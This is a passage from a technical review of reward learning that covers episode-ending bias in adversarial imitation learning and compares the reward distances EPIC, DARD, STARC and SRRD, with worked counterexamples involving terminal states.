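Many tasks can end in failure as well as success. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that Discriminator-Actor-Critic sends every ending to the same absorbing state. If most of the return comes from ⊥, the agent may not distinguish a good ending from a bad one. The numbers above support this concern, since 97.1 of the 98.1 for finishing comes from time spent in ⊥. An agent that ends the episode with a step the expert never took would lose only 0.98, and errors in the value estimates could easily hide that difference.

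They recommend AIRL's form, log D − log(1 − D), without a learned reward for ⊥, and call it neutral because it can take either sign. Their argument assumes an ideal classifier that gives R for the expert's action and, with the neutral form, −R for any other. One step before the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between wrong and right actions earns

$$-R+\gamma R-\gamma^2R+\dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

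so looping never pays. With a positive form that gives 0 for wrong actions, the same loop earns γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is nearly 50R. The neutral form also discourages quitting early, because the wrong last step costs R where the expert's would earn R.

Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends it. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes from three training runs.

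| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The neutral form did best, although its lead over the negative form is modest for only three runs. Jena and colleagues used their own on-policy version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, so its row doesn't show how the original off-policy algorithm would do. Their objection suggests a simple change to the original: give each type of ending its own absorbing state. The states for bad endings would then never appear in the expert's data, and the classifier could assign a low reward to every step spent in them. This requires software that reports how each episode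 ended.

Some methods still choose the reward's sign by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes one that calculates the reward from an estimate of the expert's policy. In robot manipulation tasks that end on success, positive rewards encourage the agent to avoid finishing, so the method subtracts an upper bound on the reward to keep it always negative. This is reasonable if success is the only way an episode can end, but if dropping the object also ended the episode, the negative rewards would give the robot a reason to drop it.

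### Why studies disagree about the best form

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight ways to turn D into a reward and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With five demonstrations per task, the positive form reached at least 91 per cent of expert performance in all six simulated control tasks. The neutral and negative forms both did well in HalfCheetah and Reacher but scored about zero in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. In BipedalWalker, the neutral form scored 32 per cent and the negative form about zero.

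The way episodes end explains this pattern. HalfCheetah and Reacher episodes stop only at a time limit, while in the other four tasks a failure such as a fall can end the episode early. Wang suggests that the bias towards staying alive may be less widespread than people think. But the experiments could hardly have revealed this bias, because none of the six tasks rewards an agent for ending an episode sooner.

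Making the reward positive wasn't sufficient either. The reward e^D, which is always between 1 and e, failed in Ant and did poorly in Hopper and Walker2d. Wang suspects that this reward harms early learning because even steps very unlike the expert's earn at least 1. The training algorithm also mattered. In BipedalWalker, the neutral form worked well with TD3, an off-policy method, but poorly with PPO.

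Newer work has searched for a better formula automatically. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose and combine 200 candidate formulas, and tested each by training an agent in a simplified Space Invaders. With x = log D − log(1 − D), the best was

$$r(x) = 0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1]$$

It outperformed the existing forms on average in simulated robot tasks and in two other simplified Atari games. The negative and neutral forms did badly in those games, and Chirra and colleagues think that mostly negative rewards led agents to end episodes early.

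The new formula stays between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for steps that look random. This limits the reward for merely surviving but doesn't remove it. In the three-state task, the formula gives 0.25 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.53 for entering the goal and 0 for moving back. At γ = 0.99, looping still earns a higher return than the expert's route, which would come out ahead only if the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 were below about 0.011. The search might have found a different formula if it had included a task that should be finished quickly.

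### The information in the ending itself

The documentation of imitation, the software library introduced in the first section, contains an objection that also applies to unbiased methods. A hand-designed ending still reveals information about the goal, and in CartPole and MountainCar a program only has to learn a single bit, the sign of the reward. Correcting the bias, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does, only lets all algorithms exploit this information equally.

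The library's default error for episodes of varying length therefore covers GAIL and AIRL as well as learning from comparisons. Behavioural cloning is exempt, as is DAgger, a method that asks the expert for further actions during training. Both learn from individual steps and can't use the ending. Setting `allow_variable_horizon=True` disables the check, and the documentation lists three situations in which this may be appropriate:

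- The purpose is to study the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and variable horizons.
- The run is only a software test to confirm that the code works.
- The ending is trivial compared with the task, as when an episode stops if a robot falls over but the goal is to solve a Rubik's cube. Researchers should then disclose prominently that the ending provides information.

The library's developers recommend fixed-horizon tasks for other evaluations. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a companion collection that includes versions of common benchmarks without episode boundaries or other clues, such as a score visible on the screen. The observations in these versions also include anything the agent needs to work out the reward.

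Fixed horizons make the test cleaner but have drawbacks. Chirra and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in the robot tasks but kept the natural endings in the Atari games, because fixed lengths made performance significantly worse there. Demonstrations of equal length also leave the constant shift undetermined. This is harmless in the test, but using the learned reward where episodes can end early still requires evidence about the zero point.

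If a study has to keep variable endings, a few inexpensive checks can separate imitation from the effects of the ending:

- Train the same agent with the classifier fixed at 0.5. Only performance above this baseline can come from the demonstrations.
- Run the code on both of Freire and colleagues' small tasks. An unbiased method should succeed at staying and at leaving.
- Report episode lengths and the type of ending along with the return. In GoToDoor, the negative form produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but opened the right door less often.

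## Measuring the distance between two rewards with EPIC

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's return under the intended reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. A low return may mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed. Even if the return is high, the reward may be wrong in ways that do not show up in this environment, like the learned ranking of outcomes A, C and B in the first section. Training is also slow. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares the reward functions directly, after removing differences that should not affect behaviour.

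The comparison needs a second reward, which in a benchmark is the true reward. Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in large clusters of similar rewards, although rewards from methods that make the same mistake will cluster too.

### What EPIC treats as equivalent

Two bounded rewards are equivalent in this framework if some number λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ satisfy

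$$R_B - \lambda R_A = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every combination of s, a and s', including steps that can never occur. Since the setting is endless and discounted, the definition puts no condition on Φ at terminal states and so also covers nonzero terminal potentials, which can change the best policy when episodes stop.

With discounting, the definition already covers adding a constant c to the reward, because the potential c/(γ − 1) produces that shift. At γ = 1 this potential does not exist. According to a footnote in the paper, a shift would make the values of an undiscounted task diverge, and adding a constant to Φ has no effect at γ = 1. This explanation is enough for tasks that never end. In an undiscounted task whose episodes end, however, values stay finite after a shift, and the shift can change the best policy. The formal definition correctly treats the original and shifted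 rewards as different in this case, but the distance between them is still zero, as the calculation below shows.

### Removing the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S and S' are random states, drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. Write m(s) for the average reward of a step from s to a random state, and m̄ for the average of m(s) over all states. The formula then becomes

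$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Shaping by Φ adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term. If Φ̄ is the average potential, it also adds γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s) and (γ − 1)Φ̄ to m̄. The total change is

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s)\big) - \gamma(\gamma-1)\bar\Phi = 0$$

A constant shift raises every reward and every average by c, so

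$$C(R+c) = (R + c) + \gamma\,(m(s')+c) - (m(s)+c) - \gamma\,(\bar m+c)$$
$$= C(R) + c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c = C(R)$$

This holds at any γ, including 1.

The example task has two states, x and y, and the agent can stay or switch at every step. Reward A gives 1 for moving from x to y, and reward B gives 1 for staying in y. The shaped version of A uses potentials of 0 for x and 10 for y, with γ = 0.9. All averages are taken over equally likely states.

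| Step | A | A after shaping | Canonical form of both | B | Canonical form of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | −0.225 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.225 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.725 |
| y to y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 | 1 | 0.725 |

### From canonical forms to a distance

The second stage measures how closely the two canonical rewards rise and fall together over a chosen set of steps. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the distance is

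$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change its correlation with another reward, so EPIC removes constant shifts twice.

In the example, A and its shaped version have a distance of 0 (0.29 without the first stage). A and B have a correlation of −0.38 and a distance of 0.83. The agent should leave x under both rewards, but it should then leave y under A and stay there under B.

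EPIC is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate, because a researcher can compare every new reward with an easier substitute instead. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, for example, each new reward's distance to the substitute differs from its distance to the true reward by at most 0.05.

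The user has to choose a state distribution and an action distribution for the averages in the canonical form, and a coverage distribution over whole steps for the correlation. If a state has no weight in either the state distribution or the coverage distribution, its rewards don't affect the result. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible steps broadly. Broad averages also limit the influence of a single odd reward. With nine equally likely states, five equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, changing one step's reward by 1 changes the correction in the canonical form by at most 0.025.

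### The regret bound

A small distance should mean that an agent trained on one reward loses little under the other. Let π_A and π_B be optimal for R_A and R_B. Suppose there is a number K such that, at every time t, neither policy takes any particular step with a probability greater than K times that step's weight in the coverage distribution. Then the regret, the return lost under R_A by following π_B, satisfies

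$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. If the coverage leaves out a step that one of the policies takes, no K exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

The proof scales both canonical rewards to the same size, so EPIC equals half the root-mean-square difference between them. It then bounds how much this difference can change a policy's return, and converts the bound back to the original reward.

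The bound is loose. In a 3-by-3 grid with five actions, a fixed start, deterministic transitions and equal weight on all 405 combinations of state, action and next state, K is 405. At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is then 648,000 times the product of the reward's size and the distance. Two returns cannot differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative for distances above roughly 0.006. It is mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

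*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds that the identity behind the proof requires the coverage distribution to match the one used for the canonical form, with s and s' independent. In recorded behaviour s' depends on s, so the bound as proved does not strictly apply to most of EPIC's experiments. The proof also assumes that episodes never end. A footnote extends it to finite episodes by assuming a fixed terminal state, so that the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T) is the same for every policy. With discounting, this also requires every episode to have the same length T.

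No distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the agent's actions don't affect the next state and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good, so regret is zero for any pair of such rewards.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own. The first, NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class), searches for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to the other. In large tasks this means training a neural network to find the best potential, and the search can stop far from the right answer.

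The second, episode return correlation (ERC), calculates the return of each recorded episode under both rewards and applies the same distance formula to the two lists of returns. Shaping changes an episode's return by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so ERC is unaffected if all episodes have the same start state, end state and length. In endless discounted tasks, they only need to have the same start state.

With several starting states, shaping can move the ERC distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose episodes begin in one of two states, and a designer gives one of those states a huge potential under both rewards. Episodes from that state then have much lower returns under both rewards, which outweighs all other differences in return and moves the distance towards 0. If the potential has opposite signs under the two rewards, the distance moves towards 1.

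However, ERC can detect a constant shift when episodes differ in length. In CartPole without discounting, subtracting 2 from each reward of 1 reverses the order of all returns and gives an ERC distance of 1.

### What the experiments found

The first test used hand-written rewards on a 3-by-3 grid. A reward called Sparse and a rescaled, shaped version called Dense looked different but had an EPIC distance of 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27, although they have the same best policy when moves always succeed. If the agent sometimes slips, its best policy under Cliff is to take a penalty of 1 to walk further from a drop where the penalty is 4. The rollout method would miss this difference unless the test environment was slippery.

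In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. Between a sparse reward and its shaped equivalent, EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. NPEC's distance was too high because its search failed, and ERC's was too high because the starting positions varied. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies instead would take over four hours.

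The PointMaze experiment tested whether the distance between rewards predicts performance. The agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, and the wall is in a different place in a second version of the maze. The researchers learned rewards from reward labels, from comparisons of five-step clips and from demonstrations with AIRL, then trained nine agents from scratch on each. They measured EPIC with coverage from random actions, an expert's behaviour and a mixture that switches between the two. The table gives returns under the true reward, and higher values are better.

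| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
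| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances went with good returns in both mazes. The two AIRL rewards failed, even though the agents trained alongside them had scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. Those rewards were apparently adequate for the steps these agents took, but not for the steps a new agent takes while it is still learning.

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to fool the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random agents rarely reach that state and experts almost never do, so with either kind of coverage Mirage looked better than any learned reward. Only the mixture visited the state often enough to reveal the problem. Someone using a new reward can't know in advance where such a state might be, so a low distance is weaker evidence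 when coverage is narrow.

The paper does not state whether its episodes had a fixed length. The ERC calculation in PointMass used 131,072 episodes and about 6.55 million steps, an average of 50 steps per episode. Episodes fixed at 50 steps would give this average, but so could episodes of varying length. All the returns of trained agents come from PointMaze, so the experiments leave open how well EPIC predicts performance when the agent decides how long an episode lasts. The five-step comparisons couldn't determine the constant shift, and an error in it would not have changed the EPIC distance.

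### Steps that cannot happen

The canonical form averages over steps from any state to any other, whether or not the environment allows them. This makes EPIC independent of the environment, but a learned reward was never trained on the impossible steps. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that step could be almost any number, and EPIC would include it in the average.

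Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick plausible next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. Shaping and constant shifts cancel as before, and the last stage is the same correlation. In the final term, the step from S' to S'' may still be impossible, but the two states are at least close together.

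Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. One hand-made reward matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and returned random noise on all others. With random coverage in Bouncing Balls, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC, although agents trained on it did well.

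In Reacher, with the same coverage, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from comparisons (0.165) than for one learned from reward labels (0.182). This order was wrong, since agents trained on the two rewards scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ordered the rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 gave little indication of how much the agents' performance would differ. Results with a learned model of the environment were similar.

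DARD is a better choice than EPIC for learned rewards if the environment will stay the same. DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps all have nearly equal rewards, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance per step and gets a reward of minus its distance from a goal. Noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues also don't prove a regret bound for DARD.

### A distance tied to regret

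Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC measures regret on the wrong scale. A loss of 1 matters a great deal if the best and worst policies differ by 1, and very little if they differ by 1,000. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

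where J₁ is the expected return under R₁. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and neither is any similar distance that removes only shaping and scale.

The proof starts with a reward and its negative, makes both very small, and adds the same large term to each. This term averages to zero in the given environment. The two resulting rewards are nearly the same, but their best policies remain opposite.

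Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and two actions, a and b. From either state, each action leads to X or Y with equal probability.

| Reward and action | Next state X | Next state Y | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, action a | 10.01 | −9.99 | 0.01 |
| R₁, action b | −10.01 | 9.99 | −0.01 |
| R₂, action a | 9.99 | −10.01 | −0.01 |
| R₂, action b | −9.99 | 10.01 | 0.01 |

With uniform distributions the EPIC distance is 0.001, but the best policy for R₂ is the worst one for R₁. EPIC's bound still holds, since the regret is 0.02/(1 − γ) and the bound, with K = 2 for a random start, is 0.32/(1 − γ). The bound allows this regret because it is proportional to the size of the individual rewards, about 10, while soundness depends on the regret relative to the range of achievable returns, which is only 0.02/(1 − γ).

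Soundness is the more useful guarantee for a single known environment, but EPIC's result is reasonable for a reward that may be used in other environments. For instance, if both actions always led to X, both rewards would strongly favour a.

Skalse and colleagues' alternative is a family of distances called STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance puts each reward into a canonical form, divides it by its size unless it is zero, and measures the gap between the results. The canonical form removes shaping as well as any redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action that leaves the expected reward unchanged. One such form is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

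$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The expectation is over the next states that the environment actually produces, and V^π is the value of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the example above, VAL leaves only the expected rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, so R₁ and R₂ become exact opposites.

For finite sets of states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound. They also prove a converse bound, that a large distance implies a correspondingly large regret for some pair of policies. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds matches a STARC distance up to a factor that stays between two positive constants. These results again assume endless runs, so a task that stops needs its absorbing state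 and its rewards in that state written out.

EPIC lacks the second bound. If a reward is always positive for one action in one state and zero for everything else, the best policy is to take that action as often as possible. Two such rewards can give different amounts for different next states and have a positive EPIC distance, even though they rank all policies identically in every environment. DARD can fail in the same way, because rewards for impossible steps may still enter its last term.

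Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards on random tasks with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL when all three used the same measures of size and distance. Different measures raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. VAL's advantage over the other two is clear but moderate. Estimates in continuous tasks are harder to interpret. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90, compared with 1.71 between the true reward and its negative. Sampling noise inflated the estimates, but they still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

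### When the data cover few steps

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers the case where rewards are known only for the steps in a data set. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages need rewards for many of the missing steps. DARD needs fewer of them but is still sensitive to gaps. STARC's VAL requires the values of a policy, and Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that estimating these can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid.

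Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) keeps EPIC's two stages but adds further averages to the canonical form to handle samples with varied distributions of steps. They tested it in settings from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one experiment, they learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent each reward came from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents farther apart, than under the earlier distances. However, identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret, and two rewards can be easy to tell apart even if they lead to the same best policy.

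## When two rewards at distance zero call for different behaviour

EPIC removes potential-based shaping and constant shifts before it compares two rewards, so rewards that differ only in these ways are at distance zero. In a task that can end, however, either difference may change what the agent should do. The counterexamples and the numbers for the two-path example below are derived from the published definitions and are not published findings.

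### Two failures

In the two-path example at γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward makes "short" the best path instead of "long". An agent that follows the shifted reward therefore gets a return of 2 under the original reward instead of 2.71. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is still 0, whatever distributions the user chooses, because the shift cancels inside the canonical form.

For the second failure, we keep the original rewards and add shaping with a potential of 2 at the end of "short" and 0 everywhere else. The step into that end gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises the return of "short" from 2 to 3.8, while "long" stays at 2.71. The preferred ending changes from "long" to "short", but the EPIC distance is again 0. It is also 0 in the two-ending example from Grześ, where shaping leads the agent to an ending worth 0 instead of one worth 100.

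In both cases, a distance of zero is correct for a different task, in which the agent keeps collecting reward after the episode ends. If the shift also applies after the end, the agent receives −1 on every later step forever. Both paths then lose a total of 10, as they do with the corrected last step, so "long" is still best. With the shaping term, an agent that stays at the end of "short" receives −0.2 per step, which adds up to −1.8 and cancels the bonus.

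Estimating EPIC in practice can introduce this other task unnoticed. For each recorded step from s to s', Gleave and colleagues estimate the average reward for leaving s' by evaluating the reward function on sampled actions and next states. They do this even when s' is terminal, although no agent ever leaves a terminal state. A reward function given by a formula or neural network still returns a number there, which includes any constant added to its output.

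### Adding the absorbing state

The repair is to add ⊥ to the set of states and fix every reward from it at zero. Suppose a shift then adds c only to steps that start before the end. As before, m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, m̄ is its average over sampled states, and the canonical form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

For a step from an ordinary state, the shift raises R by c and m(s) by c. It raises m(s') by c if s' is an ordinary state and by 0 if s' is ⊥. It raises m̄ by cp, where p is the probability that a sampled state is not ⊥. The total change is

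$$c + \gamma c\,\mathbf 1[s'\neq\bot] - c - \gamma c\,p = c\gamma\big(\mathbf 1[s'\neq\bot] - p\big)$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Steps within ⊥ follow the same formula. The part with p is the same for every step, so the correlation ignores it. What remains is a gap of cγ between steps that continue the episode and steps that end it.

To apply this to the two-path example, we treat both ends as ⊥ and let rewards depend only on the state and action. The two actions are equally likely and matter only at the start, so the average reward for leaving the start is 1.5 under the original reward and 0.5 under the shifted one. The table leaves out the shared constant −γm̄.

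| Step | Original: R + γm(s') − m(s) | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start to ⊥ ("short") | 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Start to first intermediate state | 1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| First to second intermediate state | 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Second intermediate state to ⊥ | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The two continuing steps fall by 0.9 and the two ending steps stay the same, as the formula predicts. With equal weights, the means are 0.45 and 0. The deviations from them are (0.05, −0.05, 0.45, −0.45) and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), so

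$$\rho = \frac{0.05\times0.5 + 0.05\times0.5}{\sqrt{0.41\times0.5}} \approx 0.110,\qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.110}{2}} \approx 0.667$$

The repair also reveals the shaping failure. When the reward for choosing "short" includes the bonus of 1.8, the canonical values are (1.4, −0.5, 0.9, 0) and the distance from the original is 0.49.

A positive distance doesn't prove that the best policy has changed. Adding 1 before the end gives a distance of 0.26 and adding 10 gives 0.41, but "long" stays best in both cases. A shift of −0.42 is just enough to make "short" best, and its distance is 0.31, between the other two. No threshold on the repaired distance can therefore separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Telling them apart requires the size of the shift and the swap formula, which puts the reversal at about −0.415 here.

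### Keeping valid shaping at zero

Fixing all rewards from ⊥ at zero also prevents the shaping terms in EPIC's averages from cancelling. Those averages include impossible steps from ⊥ back to ordinary states, and true shaping would add γΦ(s') to those steps. For example, shaping with potentials of 1 and 2 on the intermediate states of "long", and 0 at the start and at ⊥, does not change which behaviour is optimal, but the repaired distance is 0.22 when all four states are equally likely in the averages.

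One solution is to use ⊥ in place of the random states in the averages. EPIC's invariance proof allows any state distribution, so the user can put all the weight on ⊥:

$$C_\bot(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,\bot) - R(s,A,\bot)\big]$$

If the potential of ⊥ is 0, shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term, −γΦ(s') to the second and Φ(s) to the third. These additions sum to zero. The shift still leaves a gap of cγ between continuing and ending steps. The values in the table above don't change, because those rewards don't depend on the next state.

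If the potential of ⊥ is some other number C, continuing steps change by −γ(1 − γ)C relative to ending steps. A shift of −(1 − γ)C would produce the same gap. The gap disappears at γ = 1, as expected when every episode ends and all ends have the same potential.

The drawback is that the formula needs a reward for ending the episode immediately from every state, including states where this can't happen. A learned reward may be unreliable on such steps. Putting all the weight on ⊥ also makes the formula more sensitive to a few odd values than a broad average would be.

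### Where the repair fails

If the coverage distribution contains no ending steps, s' is never ⊥, and the shift changes all canonical values by the same amount. This doesn't affect the correlation, so the distance is 0 again. Ending steps can be missing if a program stores only steps with a recorded successor, or if the data come from clips taken from the middle of episodes.

The distance can also be close to zero when ending steps are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 ends an episode, γ is 0.99, and the original canonical rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with endings. A shift of −1 then gives a distance of only 0.016. In the PointMaze experiment, even the best learned reward was further than this from the true reward. If half the weight is on ending steps, the same shift gives a distance of 0.23. Anyone measuring the distance should therefore collect extra endings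 and report results with and without the added weight.

The repair also fails if the code evaluates a reward network at terminal states instead of setting the reward there to zero. Training data normally contain terminal states only as the result of a step, so the network must extrapolate the reward for a step that starts from one. Wulfe and colleagues found the same problem with impossible steps, but here it arises when an episode ends normally.

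An error of k in the reward for leaving ⊥ adds γk to the canonical value of every ending step. In the two-path example, suppose the network has learned the shifted reward and also gives −1 at ⊥. Its canonical values become (−0.4, −0.5, 0, −0.9), the original values minus 0.9. The distance falls from 0.667 to 0, so the failure recurs even though ⊥ is in the state set.

Episodes that stop only because of a time limit need different treatment. Their last step should lead to the state the agent was actually in. Sending it to ⊥ would put a zero where the task continues, so the distance would depend on the experimenter's time limit.

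### What happens to the regret bound

EPIC's regret bound requires the coverage distribution to include every step that either optimal policy takes, at every time t. In the two-path example, both policies reach ⊥ within three steps and stay there, so the step from ⊥ to itself has probability 1 at every later time. Samples that stop at termination give this step a weight of 0, so no finite K satisfies the condition. The condition fails for any task of this kind, however many episodes the researcher records.

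Adding steps from ⊥ to itself meets this condition. With five equally weighted kinds of step, K = 10 is enough even if the two actions in ⊥ split the weight of the ⊥-to-⊥ step equally. The distance rises only from 0.667 to 0.673. But recorded steps still don't meet the independence condition that Skalse and colleagues point out.

All the conditions hold if every combination of the four states, two actions and four next states has equal weight. The distance is then 0.37 and K is 32. The bound on the regret is about 2,000, but the actual regret is 0.71, which is the most any policy can lose in this task. Including ⊥ makes the theorem apply, but the useful information still comes from the distance, not the bound.

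### Other distances on the same task

The other distances differ in how they handle the end of an episode, and some do worse than the repaired EPIC. The table compares the original reward at γ = 0.9 with three altered versions. In every row except the first, either ⊥ is a state with zero reward or the calculation uses complete returns. STARC uses the VAL form with a random policy, and its values are halved so that every scale runs from 0 to 1.

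| Distance | Shift of −1 (best path changes) | Shift of +1 (best path stays) | Potential of 2 at the end of "short" (best path changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC without ⊥ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC with ⊥ | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Return correlation (ERC) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| STARC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SRRD | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

**Return correlation.** The shift of −1 reverses the order of the two returns, so the ERC distance is 1. The correlation between two pairs of returns can only be 1 or −1, and real data would give something in between. ERC's weakness is that potentials at the starting states can change the distance. Suppose there are two starting states, each with the same two paths, and one state has a potential of 10. Shaping changes the undiscounted returns from (2, 3, 2, 3) to (−8, −7, 2, 3), which gives a distance of 0.67 even though the better path from each state is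 unchanged. Calculating the correlation separately for each starting state brings the distance back to 0.

Gleave and colleagues found one case in Hopper where ERC was more informative than EPIC. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflipping reward, while ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. They still advise against using ERC alone. Their other baseline, NPEC, cannot detect constant shifts because its search deliberately removes them by adjusting a constant added to every reward, along with the potential.

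DARD gives the reverse of the correct result in all three columns. Its transformed values on the four steps are (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0) for the original reward and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) after the shift of −1, so the two are perfectly correlated. After the harmless shift of +1, the values are (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0), which are perfectly negatively correlated with those for the original reward.

This is because DARD's transformation uses only the current reward and the average reward one step later. Over two steps, "short" earns 2 and "long" earns 1.9, so "short" looks better. The third reward makes "long" the better path, but it is left out of the comparison at the start. Skalse and colleagues had warned that a reward and its DARD transformation might rank policies differently. The two-path example confirms this, since an agent trained on the transformed original reward would choose "short".

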